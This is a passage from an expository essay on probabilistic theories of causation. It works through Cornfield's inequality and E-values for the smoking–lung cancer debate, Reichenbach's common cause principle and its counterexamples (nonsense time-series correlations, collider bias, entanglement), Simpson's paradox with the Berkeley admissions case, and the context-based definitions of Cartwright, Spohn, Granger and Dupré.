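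Fisher also pointed out that, in the data then available, lung cancer patients were less likely than other people to inhale. He wrote that anyone who infers from a correlation that cigarettes cause cancer should also believe that inhaling the smoke protects against it. This is a fair objection to inferring causes directly from probability differences, but it does not make the genetic explanation any more likely.

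The twin data make it likely that genes influence smoking, but they provide no evidence that the same genes influence lung cancer. Fisher relied instead on the general view that genes predispose people to all types of cancer. The barometer formula multiplies the two influences together, so a common cause that acts strongly on smoking but only weakly on cancer would produce little correlation. Fisher did not estimate how strong either influence would have to be.

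### Cornfield's inequality

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) calculated how much more common a single gene, B, would have to be among smokers to explain the whole correlation between smoking and lung cancer. If smoking has no effect on lung cancer and smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

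The proof needs only a few lines. Let p₁ be the proportion of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the proportion of non-smokers who have it, with p₁ the larger. As before, e₁ and e₀ are the risks of cancer with and without B. By assumption these risks are the same for smokers and non-smokers, so

P(E|C) = p₁e₁ + (1 − p₁)e₀

P(E|not-C) = p₀e₁ + (1 − p₀)e₀.

Multiply the second equation by p₁ and the first by p₀, then subtract. The terms with e₁ cancel, which leaves

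p₁ × P(E|not-C) − p₀ × P(E|C) = e₀(p₁ − p₀).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so p₁ × P(E|not-C) is at least as large as p₀ × P(E|C). Dividing both by p₀ × P(E|not-C) gives the inequality:

p₁/p₀ ≥ P(E|C)/P(E|not-C).

To account for a risk ratio of 9, a gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. This excludes any gene that more than one non-smoker in nine carries, because no more than 100 per cent of smokers can have it. If 10 per cent of non-smokers have the gene, at least 90 per cent of smokers must. If exactly 90 per cent do, the gene accounts for the full ratio only if nobody without it ever gets lung cancer. If the gene instead multiplies the risk of cancer by 20 and 5 per cent of non-smokers have it, about 87 per cent of smokers would have to carry it to produce a ratio of 9, which makes it more than 17 times as common among them.

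A second inequality concerns the link between the gene and cancer. P(E|C) is an average of e₁ and e₀, so it is at most e₁, and for the same reason P(E|not-C) is at least e₀. The risk ratio therefore cannot exceed e₁/e₀, so the gene must itself multiply the risk of cancer by at least 9. Cornfield and colleagues rely on this in their summary when they argue that any rival agent would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes are. But Poole explains in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (2010) that their appendix proves only the first inequality. Other statisticians proved the second later.

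Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, compares Fisher's two-to-one difference between fraternal and identical twins with the required ratio of nine, but notes that the inequality is about a different ratio. The inequality compares how common a gene is among smokers and among non-smokers, whereas the twin data give only the proportion of pairs who differ in smoking habits. The rate of smoking among carriers does not give the required ratio either. If half the population had the gene, and 99.9 per cent of carriers and 98 per cent of non-carriers smoked, the gene would barely affect anyone's chance of smoking. Yet it would be more than ten times as common among smokers as among the few non-smokers.

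### The E-value

Each inequality sets a minimum for one side of the fork, but a confounder that only just meets both minimums is too weak. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives a sharper bound, which Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2016. Let x be the number of times more common the confounder is among the exposed, and let y be the factor by which it multiplies the risk of disease. The largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is

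xy / (x + y − 1).

If x and y are both 9, this is 81/17, or about 4.8, little more than half of what Fisher's gene needs. To reach a ratio of 9, the two must trade off as follows:

| Gene more common among smokers by a factor of | Gene must multiply the risk of cancer by at least |
|---|---|
| 9 | No finite factor is enough |
| 10 | 81 |
| 12 | 33 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 33 | 12 |

VanderWeele and Ding call the value at which both are equal the E-value. Setting x = y in the bound and solving for x gives

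E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed risk ratio. For a ratio of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. At least one of the gene's two associations must therefore be this strong, and if either is weaker, the other must be stronger.

These bounds are easy to weaken by mistake. *The impossible confounder* (2025), which applies the argument to COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the *product* of the two associations be at least as large as the observed ratio. A confounder with two associations of 3 would meet that condition for an observed ratio of 9, but by Ding and VanderWeele's bound it could produce a ratio of at most 1.8, far too small to explain the data.

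A large E-value also does not make a finding reliable. The Norwegian figures on vitamin A and lung cancer give a risk ratio of about 6, and so an E-value of about 11, but they are based on 19 patients. The calculation takes the risk ratio as given and does not allow for chance or for errors in deciding who was exposed.

### The same argument with ΔP

One can run the argument with differences instead of ratios. Subtracting the equation for P(E|not-C) from the one for P(E|C) gives

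ΔP = (p₁ − p₀) × (e₁ − e₀).

Neither bracketed term can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as ΔP. Cornfield and colleagues derived this equation but thought it led to "no useful conclusion". Schield and Poole disagree with that assessment, and Poole gives a case in which the equation would have helped.

In 1959 Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, compared the psychological traits of smokers and non-smokers. The largest difference was in how many said they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers did, compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers, a ratio of 2.6. A common cause can fully explain smokers' higher death rate from a disease only if this ratio is at least as large as the ratio of the death rates. Bad temper therefore could not explain the association with lung cancer, where smokers in one large American study had 10.7 times the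 death rate of non-smokers. But it could not be ruled out in this way for coronary artery disease, where smokers' death rate was only 1.7 times as high.

The test based on differences shows that bad temper cannot fully explain the result. Over the 44 months of the American study, the risk of dying from coronary disease was about 0.013 higher for smokers, while the difference in bad temper was only 18/903 − 7/903, or 0.012. Even if every bad-tempered person had died of heart disease in that time and nobody else had, the trait could not have produced the full gap. Poole suspects that neglect of this test delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state unequivocally until 1979.

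The ratio test sets a demanding standard for rare diseases such as lung cancer, where differences in probability are small, while the difference test is more useful for common diseases. In the extreme case of Hume's fourth rule, the effect occurs exactly when the candidate cause does, so ΔP is 1 and both brackets must equal 1. A single common cause can then explain the regularity only if it also occurs exactly when the candidate cause and the effect do.

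### What happened to the gene

None of these inequalities proves that there is no confounder. Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Schield quotes, points out that Cornfield and colleagues did not claim to rule out a confounder strong enough to explain a ninefold risk, only that plausible candidates are hard to find. Their argument combines the mathematics with the judgement that a trait shared by nearly all smokers but few non-smokers ought to be conspicuous. Nobody had found or suggested such a trait.

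Later researchers could look for Fisher's gene directly. According to StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog, twin studies and studies that measured genes found that genetic differences contribute too little to lung cancer to explain its correlation with smoking. Experiments on animals, including beagles made to smoke, also showed that tobacco smoke could cause cancer.

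## Correlations without a common cause

Screening off can expose a spurious cause only if some earlier factor does the screening. Reichenbach thought such a factor always exists. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes Reichenbach's original wording: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out at the same moment by chance.

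The exact version of the principle, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is that if C and E are positively correlated, then either one causes the other or an earlier common cause forms a conjunctive fork with them and so screens off one from the other. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, points out that this combines two independent claims, that a common cause exists and that it screens off one from the other.

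If both claims are true, every spurious probability difference disappears once we hold the right earlier factors fixed. If either is false, Suppes's test may count some spurious causes as genuine.

The principle concerns kinds of event, not single occasions. In Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe, the two leading actors tend to fall ill together because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose they eat tainted food on 10 per cent of nights, and each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, compared with 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were independent. But the food was tainted on only 88 per cent of the nights when both are ill. On the other 12 per cent, they fell ill independently.

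### Chance in small samples

If someone tosses a fair coin five times on Monday and five times on Tuesday, the day does not affect the chance of heads. But if C is "Tuesday" and E is "heads", ΔP among these ten tosses is zero only when both days have the same number of heads. The probability of that is 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent, so by symmetry ΔP is positive in about 38 per cent of such experiments. With 500 tosses a day, the standard deviation of ΔP falls from 0.32 to 0.03.

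This is not an exception to Reichenbach's principle, because the principle is about probabilities and the coin has the same probability of heads on both days. But this defence works only if probabilities are more than counts of what happened. Suppose someone melts down the coin after the tenth toss. If probability is the proportion in an actual, finite class, as Venn thought, those ten tosses may be the whole class, and Tuesday may well have raised the probability of heads.

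### Trends over time

Correlations without a common cause can persist even in larger samples. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.95. If the 46 years were independent draws from a population with no correlation, the coefficient would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the odds against a value as high as 0.95 would be many millions to one.

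Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributes both trends to the progress of science. He thought this absurd, and he also rejected the suggestion that the common factor was time, writing, "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor". He traced the problem to the calculation of the odds, which treats each year as an independent draw. Each year's figures are usually close to the previous year's, so 46 years provide much less information than 46 independent draws.

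To illustrate this, Yule drew two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a whole cycle, but each wave is almost a straight line over a short stretch, so the correlation there is usually close to 1 or −1. If a cycle lasts centuries and the records cover a few decades, nearly every sample will give a badly misleading correlation.

Yule expected the correlation between marriages and deaths to vanish in a long enough record. That happens with his waves, but not with random walks, which he also studied. A random walk is a running total of random numbers, so each value contains the one before. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) simulated 2,000 pairs of independent walks at each of several lengths and measured their distance correlation. This measure runs from 0 to 1, and its population value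 is 0 only when two variables are independent. Lengthening the walks from 50 to 5,000 steps left the average distance correlation between them at about 0.5, but reduced the average between their individual steps from 0.244 to 0.025.

Elliott Sober used a similar case against Reichenbach. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, and San Pedro reproduces Sober's illustrative figures:

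| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Let C be an above-average sea level and E an above-average bread price. Both occur in years 5 to 8 and neither occurs in years 1 to 4, so P(E|C) is 1, P(E|not-C) is 0, and ΔP is 1, the maximum. The conjunction is constant in both directions, as Hume's fourth rule requires. Hume can deny that the sea raises the price of bread only because he also requires causes to be next to their effects and to come before them. Sober argues that the two quantities rise because of separate causes, so they are correlated without a common cause.

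Kevin Hoover replied in 2003 that this is an association in a sample, not a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Suppose the two levels follow independent random walks, and we could rerun history many times and record both levels in year 8 of each run. As Zhu and Xie note, two independent walks have independent levels at any given time, so these records would show no correlation. The correlation appears only when we compare different years of the same run. Sober had already answered a simpler objection, that the sample is unrepresentative, by saying that the correlation would persist over a longer period. This does not answer Hoover, because a longer period still belongs to a single history. But Hoover's reply relies on probabilities that cannot be obtained by counting actual years, so a follower of Hume who wants only actual frequencies cannot use it.

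The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another worry about this kind of defence. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so Reichenbach's own example is also a time series. If the principle does not apply to time series, it loses much of its support. But a defender may need to exclude only non-stationary series, whose probabilities change over time. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, studied paths that keep returning towards an average, and found that the correlation in a long record settles on the true value. Illnesses that people recover from are plausibly more like these paths than like random walks, which are non-stationary.

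Daniel Steel, also in 2003, accepted that Sober's correlation is genuine and explained it with a theorem that mixing two populations can create a correlation found in neither. Sober's first four years and last four years are two such populations, because C and E do not vary within either. The formula for the barometer applies, with "late in the period" in place of low pressure, and gives an excess of ½ × ½ × 1 × 1, or ¼. Lateness screens off the sea level from the bread price perfectly, but it does not cause either. In *The Common Cause Principle*, Frank Arntzenius considers another candidate, the sea level and bread price at some earlier date. Given both, their later values may well be independent, but nobody would ordinarily call this pair of facts a common cause.

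Steel concludes that Sober has found a real exception, but of a kind to which the principle cannot be applied. San Pedro thinks that such a correlation needs no causal explanation because it follows from the way the data are arranged, and so is not an "improbable coincidence". In *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, Reiss (2007) finds problems with attempts to explain the example away or to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposes a different version of the principle. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), Sober had also rejected a weaker version, using cases from evolutionary biology, where species can inherit a shared trait from a common ancestor or evolve it separately.

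Steel and San Pedro differ less than they seem to. Both accept that the two series are correlated and that no common cause explains the correlation, but they disagree about whether the principle requires one.

### Selection and colliders

A correlation can also come from the way people enter a sample. The standard example is hospital data, which Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, made famous. Suppose that C and E are independent conditions, that each affects 10 per cent of people, and that either is enough to put someone in hospital. Suppose also that the hospital admits nobody else. Among 1,000 people:

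| | Both | Only C | Only E | Neither | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hospital patients | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

A patient without C must have E, since otherwise they would not be in hospital. C therefore seems to protect against E. If the hospital also admits one in ten people with neither condition, this adds 81 patients, and ΔP is still negative, at −0.43.

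Hospital admission is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can distort a comparison if we don't hold it fixed, whereas a collider can distort one if we do. Studying only hospital patients holds admission fixed. In an invented example from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, medical students who look at all 10,000 charts find no link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, while those who look only at patients of the rheumatology clinic conclude that gout may protect against arthritis. Selecting on an effect of a collider can cause the same problem. According to *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, some researchers have suggested that collider bias explains the "obesity paradox", in which obesity often appears to be associated with lower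 mortality among older or chronically ill people but is associated with higher mortality overall.

Selection can make ΔP positive as well. In any table of this kind, ΔP has the same sign as

(both × neither) − (only C × only E).

For independent conditions the two products are equal, and here 10 × 810 = 90 × 90. The number of patients from each group is the group's count multiplied by its admission rate, so ΔP among patients is positive exactly when the product of the rates for "both" and "neither" is larger than the product of the rates for "only C" and "only E". Suppose that the hospital admits everyone with both conditions, 10 per cent of people with only one, and 5 per cent of people with neither. Out of 10,000 people, it admits 100 with both, 90 with only C, 90 with only E and 405 with neither. Among these patients, P(E|C) is 100/190, P(E|not-C) is 90/495, and ΔP is 0.34.

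Suppes's test does not help anyone whose data come only from the hospital. The test is to look for an earlier event that screens off C from E, but the correlation arose from something that happened after both.

Reichenbach's principle survives if it applies only to the general population, where C and E are uncorrelated. But a defender must then exclude any population selected by a common effect of C and E. "Common effect" is a causal notion, so the restricted principle cannot be part of a reductive analysis of causation.

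### Overlapping variables

Some correlations arise because two variables partly measure the same thing. A pupil's total mark is correlated with their mark in mathematics because the total includes it. Ratios with a shared denominator can be correlated for a similar reason. Suppose that towns have 10 or 20 churches, 10 or 20 fires a year, and 1,000 or 2,000 inhabitants, and that all eight combinations are equally common. Let C be "at least ten churches per thousand people" and E "at least ten fires per thousand people".

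Every small town meets both conditions. Half the large towns meet each condition, and a quarter meet both. P(C) is therefore ¾, and P(C & E) is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼, or ⅝, so P(E|C) is ⅚. The towns without C are all large, and half of them have E, so P(E|not-C) is ½. ΔP is ⅓, although the number of churches is independent of the number of fires. Holding population fixed reduces ΔP to zero. But in this example population doesn't influence the number of churches or fires. It affects the two rates only because both are calculated by dividing by population.

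Sometimes two events are correlated because they overlap, and no earlier event screens off one from the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dart lands at random on a board where region A lies inside region B. Landing in A guarantees landing in B, so the two are correlated. The throw precedes both, but it does not screen off one from the other if it leaves the landing point to chance.

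The natural defence is that causes and effects must be distinct events. David Lewis made this restriction in his theory, because typing "Lew" is part of typing "Lewis" and so does not cause it. Hume needs it too, since he was asking what connects events that seem "loose and separate". But the restriction is hard to state in terms of probabilities alone. One can draw any two correlated events as overlapping regions in a diagram of possible outcomes, so a rule against such overlap would exclude every correlation.

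### Common causes recorded too roughly

A real common cause may fail to screen off its effects from each other because it is recorded too coarsely. When all low pressures are put in a single category, for example, pressure still varies within that category and affects both the barometer and storms, so the barometer still appears to have some influence over storms. Screening off also fails when two events have two common causes and an investigator records only one.

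These cases do not refute the principle, because a common cause exists and its full details screen off the correlation. But they let the principle's defenders explain away any remaining correlation by saying that the common cause was incompletely described. This explanation can be tested when defenders specify the cause. If pressure is responsible, the remaining correlation should shrink as measurements of pressure become finer.

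Defenders of the common cause principle can always answer a counterexample by positing an unknown common cause if they don't have to name it. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved in 1999 that for any finite set of correlations, one can add events to the probability model that screen off all of them. San Pedro warns that these events may have no physical meaning, much like the list of birth times that screened off smoking from lung cancer. To make the principle refutable, its defenders must require more of a common cause than that it satisfy Reichenbach's conditions.

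### Chance and entanglement

Nancy Cartwright describes a factory in which a common cause does not screen off its effects from each other, however finely anyone describes the cause. The factory's process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Once the process has started, the probability of both is 0.8, while independence would require 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. In a real one, some detail such as the temperature would presumably determine whether the chemical formed, and that detail would screen off the chemical from the pollutant. The objection is good if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but weaker if the principle is supposed to follow from what "cause" means, because Cartwright's factory is at least conceivable.

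Quantum mechanics provides actual cases. Physicists can prepare two entangled particles together, send them to distant laboratories, and choose one of two measurements for each, with two possible results. Suppose a common cause fixes in advance how each particle will respond to either measurement. If the results agree for three of the four combinations of measurements, they must also agree for the fourth. Now let the target be agreement for three combinations and disagreement for the fourth. The particles can meet it for at most three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent. Leaving some responses to local chance does not raise this limit, but quantum mechanics predicts about 85 per cent, and experiments have confirmed correlations beyond the limit. John Bell's theorem thus rules out a common cause that screens off the results, if the choice of measurement in one laboratory does not influence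 the result in the other and the common cause is independent of both choices. Rédei, in *Assessing the status of the common cause principle*, still denies that there is strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach, because no experiment can directly test such assumptions about a hidden cause.

Correlations beyond Bell's limit can still have a causal explanation if influences travel faster than light, if the common cause also affects the choice of measurements, or if some causes act backwards in time. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, argue that all three proposals require fine-tuning. The choice of measurement in one laboratory does not change the probabilities of the results in the other, which is why nobody can use entangled particles to send a message. The extra causal links in these proposals would normally produce such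 a change, so their strengths must be adjusted to cancel it exactly. Wood and Spekkens also show that methods which infer causes only from which variables are independent cannot detect this difficulty, because correlations within and beyond Bell's limit can have the same pattern of independence.

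## Reversed and cancelled probability differences

A falling barometer has a positive ΔP for storms but does not cause them. Conversely, a real cause can have a zero or negative ΔP, and the probability-difference criterion then wrongly implies that it is not a cause.

### Simpson's reversal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population in which smoking causes lung cancer but smokers get the disease less often than non-smokers. Most of the smokers live in the country, and city pollution is a stronger cause of lung cancer than tobacco. To put invented numbers on this, let 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers live in the country, and take 1,000 people of each kind:

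| | Smokers | With cancer | Risk | Non-smokers | With cancer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 800 | 32 | 4% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| City | 200 | 24 | 12% | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% |

ΔP is 0.03 in the country and 0.04 in the city, but −0.01 in the whole population. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by E. H. Simpson. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) reports that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had already set it as a textbook exercise, and that Nagel suspected he had learned it from Yule's textbook.

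There is no contradiction in the table. A group of non-smokers with the smokers' addresses, 80 per cent in the country and 20 per cent in the city, would have a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8, or 2.4 per cent. This figure splits ΔP into two parts:

ΔP = (0.056 − 0.024) + (0.024 − 0.066) = 0.032 − 0.042 = −0.010.

The 0.032 is the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers who live in the same places, so it is due to smoking. The −0.042 is the difference in risk between non-smokers with the smokers' mix of addresses and non-smokers with their own, so it is due to where people live. If the link between smoking and country life were a little weaker, with 11 in 15 smokers and 4 in 15 non-smokers living in the country, the two parts would cancel, leaving both groups with a risk of about 6.1 per cent and a ΔP of exactly zero.

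This reversal cannot occur with a constant conjunction. If lung cancer followed every case of smoking, P(E|C) would be 1 in the country, in the city and overall, and P(E|not-C) could not be higher. Other causes can outweigh a cause only when it often fails to produce its effect, and the probabilistic theories were meant to accommodate exactly such causes.

### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that the school admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. If C is being a woman and E is rejection, ΔP is about 0.10. The school admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

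Individual departments made most of these decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, which explained the overall shortfall of women. Almost two-thirds of the applicants in English were women, compared with 2 per cent in mechanical engineering. When the researchers calculated the expected number of women separately for each department and added up the results, they found that the school had admitted about 60 more women than expected.

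The Berkeley case is not a strict Simpson's reversal, because the difference did not have the same sign in every department. Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying in each field were equally qualified, which they had no practical way to check.

### Background contexts

Cartwright noticed that every counterexample she knew of worked in the same way. A cause fails to raise the probability of its effect because it tends to occur together with some other factor that has a stronger influence. In her own example, smoking causes heart disease, but smokers exercise so much that they have less heart disease than other people. The remedy is to compare only cases that are alike in their other causes. In the notation used here, her definition becomes:

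C causes E exactly when P(E|C & B) > P(E|not-C & B) for every background context B.

A background context lists every other cause of E, including factors that prevent it, and marks each as present or absent. If city air and asbestos were the only causes of lung cancer besides smoking, there would be four contexts. The smoking table has two, because city air is the only other cause it includes, and smoking raises the probability of cancer in both.

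The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two variations. Brian Skyrms required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and to lower it in none. Ellery Eells sorted the possibilities into four kinds:

- a positive cause raises the probability of the effect in every context;
- a negative cause lowers it in every context;
- a neutral factor makes no difference in any context; and
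- a mixed cause is anything else, such as a factor that raises the probability in some contexts and lowers it in others.

These definitions disagree about Mackie's INUS conditions. Take the regularity E ↔ (C & A) or D from earlier, in which C produces E only with the help of A, while D produces E by itself. Both A and D help to bring about E, so both belong in the contexts:

| Context | P(E) with C | P(E) without C |
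|---|---|---|
| A without D | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 |
| D without A | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

C makes a difference only in the first context. It is a cause for Skyrms and a mixed cause for Eells, but not a cause on the definition above. Cartwright amends her condition to allow for contexts in which the effect is certain anyway, which covers the two middle rows but not the last. She could treat the last row as she treats interacting poisons. Swallowing an acid or an alkali may kill you, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright says the cause of death is acid *without* alkali, or alkali without acid. Here the cause of E would be C *with* A, which is close to Mill's view that the real cause is the whole collection of factors. Skyrms's condition fits better with the ordinary claim that C, by itself, is a cause.

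### Which factors belong in a context

A context must leave out the effects of C, because an intermediate step can screen off a cause from its effect. If smoking causes lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, holding tar fixed would make smoking look harmless.

Cartwright therefore forbids holding fixed any factor that C causes, and admits that this rule excludes too much. If roofers breathe in tar at work and also smoke more than other people, some of the extra tar in smokers' lungs comes from roofing, but the rule still forbids holding tar fixed. An investigator can often avoid this problem by holding roofing fixed instead. Eells excludes the factors that C causes and also anything that E influences, as Hitchcock (1993) explains in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*. For example, everyone having chemotherapy for lung cancer has the disease, whether or not they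 smoke, so smoking makes no difference to its probability among these patients.

Factors with no influence on E should not be held fixed either. Cartwright imagines that the Berkeley figures had evened out when the applicants were divided by how well they could roller-skate. Nobody would accept that as a defence against a charge of discrimination. Yet any third factor can reverse a probability difference if it has the right correlations. One might reply that once all the real causes are fixed, dividing by roller-skating will not change the true probabilities, and that any apparent change is an accident of limited data. Cartwright answers that such correlations can be stable over time and from sample to sample, so statistical tests do not reliably identify them. Anyone who calls them false needs an account of true probabilities that excludes them.

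Because of these rules, the definition is not reductive. To find the contexts for smoking and cancer, one must know what else causes cancer and what smoking causes, and each of those causal claims needs its own contexts. Given the probabilities, Cartwright's condition still restricts which causal claims can be true together, but more than one set of causal laws will generally fit the same probabilities. As she observes, followers of Hume will find this unsatisfactory.

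The same numbers in the smoking table could come from a different story, in which people start smoking first and smokers then move to the country because city landlords refuse to have them. Living in the country is then an effect of smoking, so it does not belong in the contexts. The right comparison is the overall one, 5.6 per cent for smokers against 6.6 for non-smokers, and smoking *lowers* the risk of lung cancer by getting people out of the city. Suppes could use time order to separate the two stories without a causal notion, because people move before they start smoking in one and afterwards in the other. But time order does not exclude roller-skating from the contexts, because applicants learn it before they apply.

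Cartwright concludes that causal laws exist over and above the laws about what goes with what, since we need them to tell good strategies from bad ones. Hoefer (2003) disagrees in *Humean Effective Strategies*, arguing that mechanisms explain why some strategies work and that nobody needs to treat causal laws as basic for this purpose. A follower of Hume would still have to describe mechanisms without mentioning causes.

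### Holding the whole past fixed

One way to avoid choosing the contexts by their causal role is to include everything in them. Spohn proposed this after noticing that Suppes would overlook some causes by looking only among factors with a positive ΔP. In an example Spohn calls a caricature of an old quarrel, patients in psychoanalysis recover from a certain neurosis no faster than untreated patients, but treatment slows the recovery of rich patients and speeds up that of poor ones. Suppose half of untreated patients recover within a year, whatever their income, compared with 30 per cent of treated rich patients and 70 per cent of treated poor ones. If each group has equal numbers of rich and poor, half the treated patients also recover, and ΔP is zero. There is no confounder this time, because the treated and untreated groups have the same incomes.

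Spohn's definition uses Z, a description of everything that actually happened before the effect, apart from the cause. If C and E both occur and C comes first, then C is a direct cause of E exactly when

P(E|C & Z) > P(E|Z).

Nothing in this condition is causal. Z contains many irrelevant facts, but Spohn thinks they do no harm. He suggests using the definition to identify them and then proving that they can be dropped without changing any result. Cartwright disagrees, because she thinks that holding irrelevant factors fixed can change the result. Her worry seems justified if probabilities are frequencies in a population. Spohn's view is more plausible if they are chances, because a fact that has nothing to do with an event presumably doesn't affect its chance.

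Z also includes whatever happened between the cause and the effect, such as the build-up of tar. The definition therefore covers only direct causes, and smoking would not be one. Spohn says that a definition of indirect causes is possible but considerably more complicated. The definition is also difficult for anyone who interprets probabilities as frequencies, because a complete history of the world up to a certain moment happens only once, leaving no other cases to count. It works better inside a statistical model with a limited number of variables, and Spohn makes it relative to a model.

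Economists have a similar definition. Clive Granger proposed that Y causes X if

P(next value of X | all knowledge) ≠ P(next value of X | all knowledge except Y),

where "all knowledge" means everything knowable about the universe up to now. The money supply causes inflation, for example, if leaving it out would change the forecast of next month's inflation, even for a forecaster who knew everything else. Spohn argues that this nearly matches his own definition. Granger asks only for a difference in probability, not an increase, but the probabilities of all the possible values of X must add up to 1, so if some of them fall, others rise.

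In practice, economists have to replace "all knowledge" with the series they have recorded, so a falling barometer will pass the test if the records leave out air pressure.

Suppes doubts that anyone can know when a context includes every relevant factor, or even that "every relevant factor" is well defined. He suggests that the women who applied to Berkeley may have been better qualified than the men, while departments favoured men among the borderline cases. Equal admission rates would hide this. For example, a department might admit 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, taking all 30 of the strong men and 20 of the 70 borderline men, but all 40 of the strong women and only 10 of the 60 borderline women. A borderline man would then have a 29 per cent chance of admission, and a borderline woman 17 per cent. Even after separating applicants by qualifications, one could divide the borderline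 cases by another factor.

Papineau (1985) points out in *Probabilities and Causes* that one needs to hold fixed only those other causes of E that are associated with C. City air matters in the smoking table because smokers and non-smokers live in different places. A gene equally common in both groups could have a large effect on cancer without distorting the comparison. This weakens Suppes's objection but does not remove it, since an investigator still has to find all the causes associated with smoking, and some may be unknown.

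### The rare gene

John Dupré objected in 1984 to the demand that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every context. If carriers of some rare gene were less likely to get lung cancer if they smoked, smoking would lower the probability of cancer in that context, so it would not be a cause of cancer on Cartwright's definition. But discovering such a gene would hardly lead anyone to withdraw the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells* (Dupré 1990) adds that, on that definition, nobody would have reason to believe the claim even now, since nobody can rule out that a few people have such a gene.

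Dupré proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect on average, in a sample that represents the whole population. In symbols, C causes E when

Σ P(E|C & B) × P(B) > Σ P(E|not-C & B) × P(B),

where Σ means adding up over all the contexts B. In the smoking example, half the population lives in the country, if there are as many smokers as non-smokers. This gives

- with smoking: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.080;
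- without smoking: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.045.

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 3.5 percentage points on average, although ΔP is −0.01. The two calculations differ only in their weights. ΔP weights the smokers' risks by where smokers live and the non-smokers' risks by where non-smokers live, while Dupré uses the whole population's addresses for both. (His average also predicts what would happen if someone made people smoke, which the next section discusses.)

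If one person in 1,000 carries the gene, wherever they live, and smoking reduces carriers' risk from 5 to 4 per cent, the average increase in risk is still 3.5 percentage points to one decimal place. Smoking would cease to be a cause on Dupré's definition only if about 78 per cent of the population had the gene.

One can do the same calculation for Berkeley. It admitted about 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women who applied in six large subjects, according to figures from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each subject by its total number of applicants, which changes the rates to 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Yet women did slightly worse than men in two of the six subjects. If these small differences are not due to chance, being a woman raised the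 probability of admission on average but was a mixed cause of it in Eells's sense.

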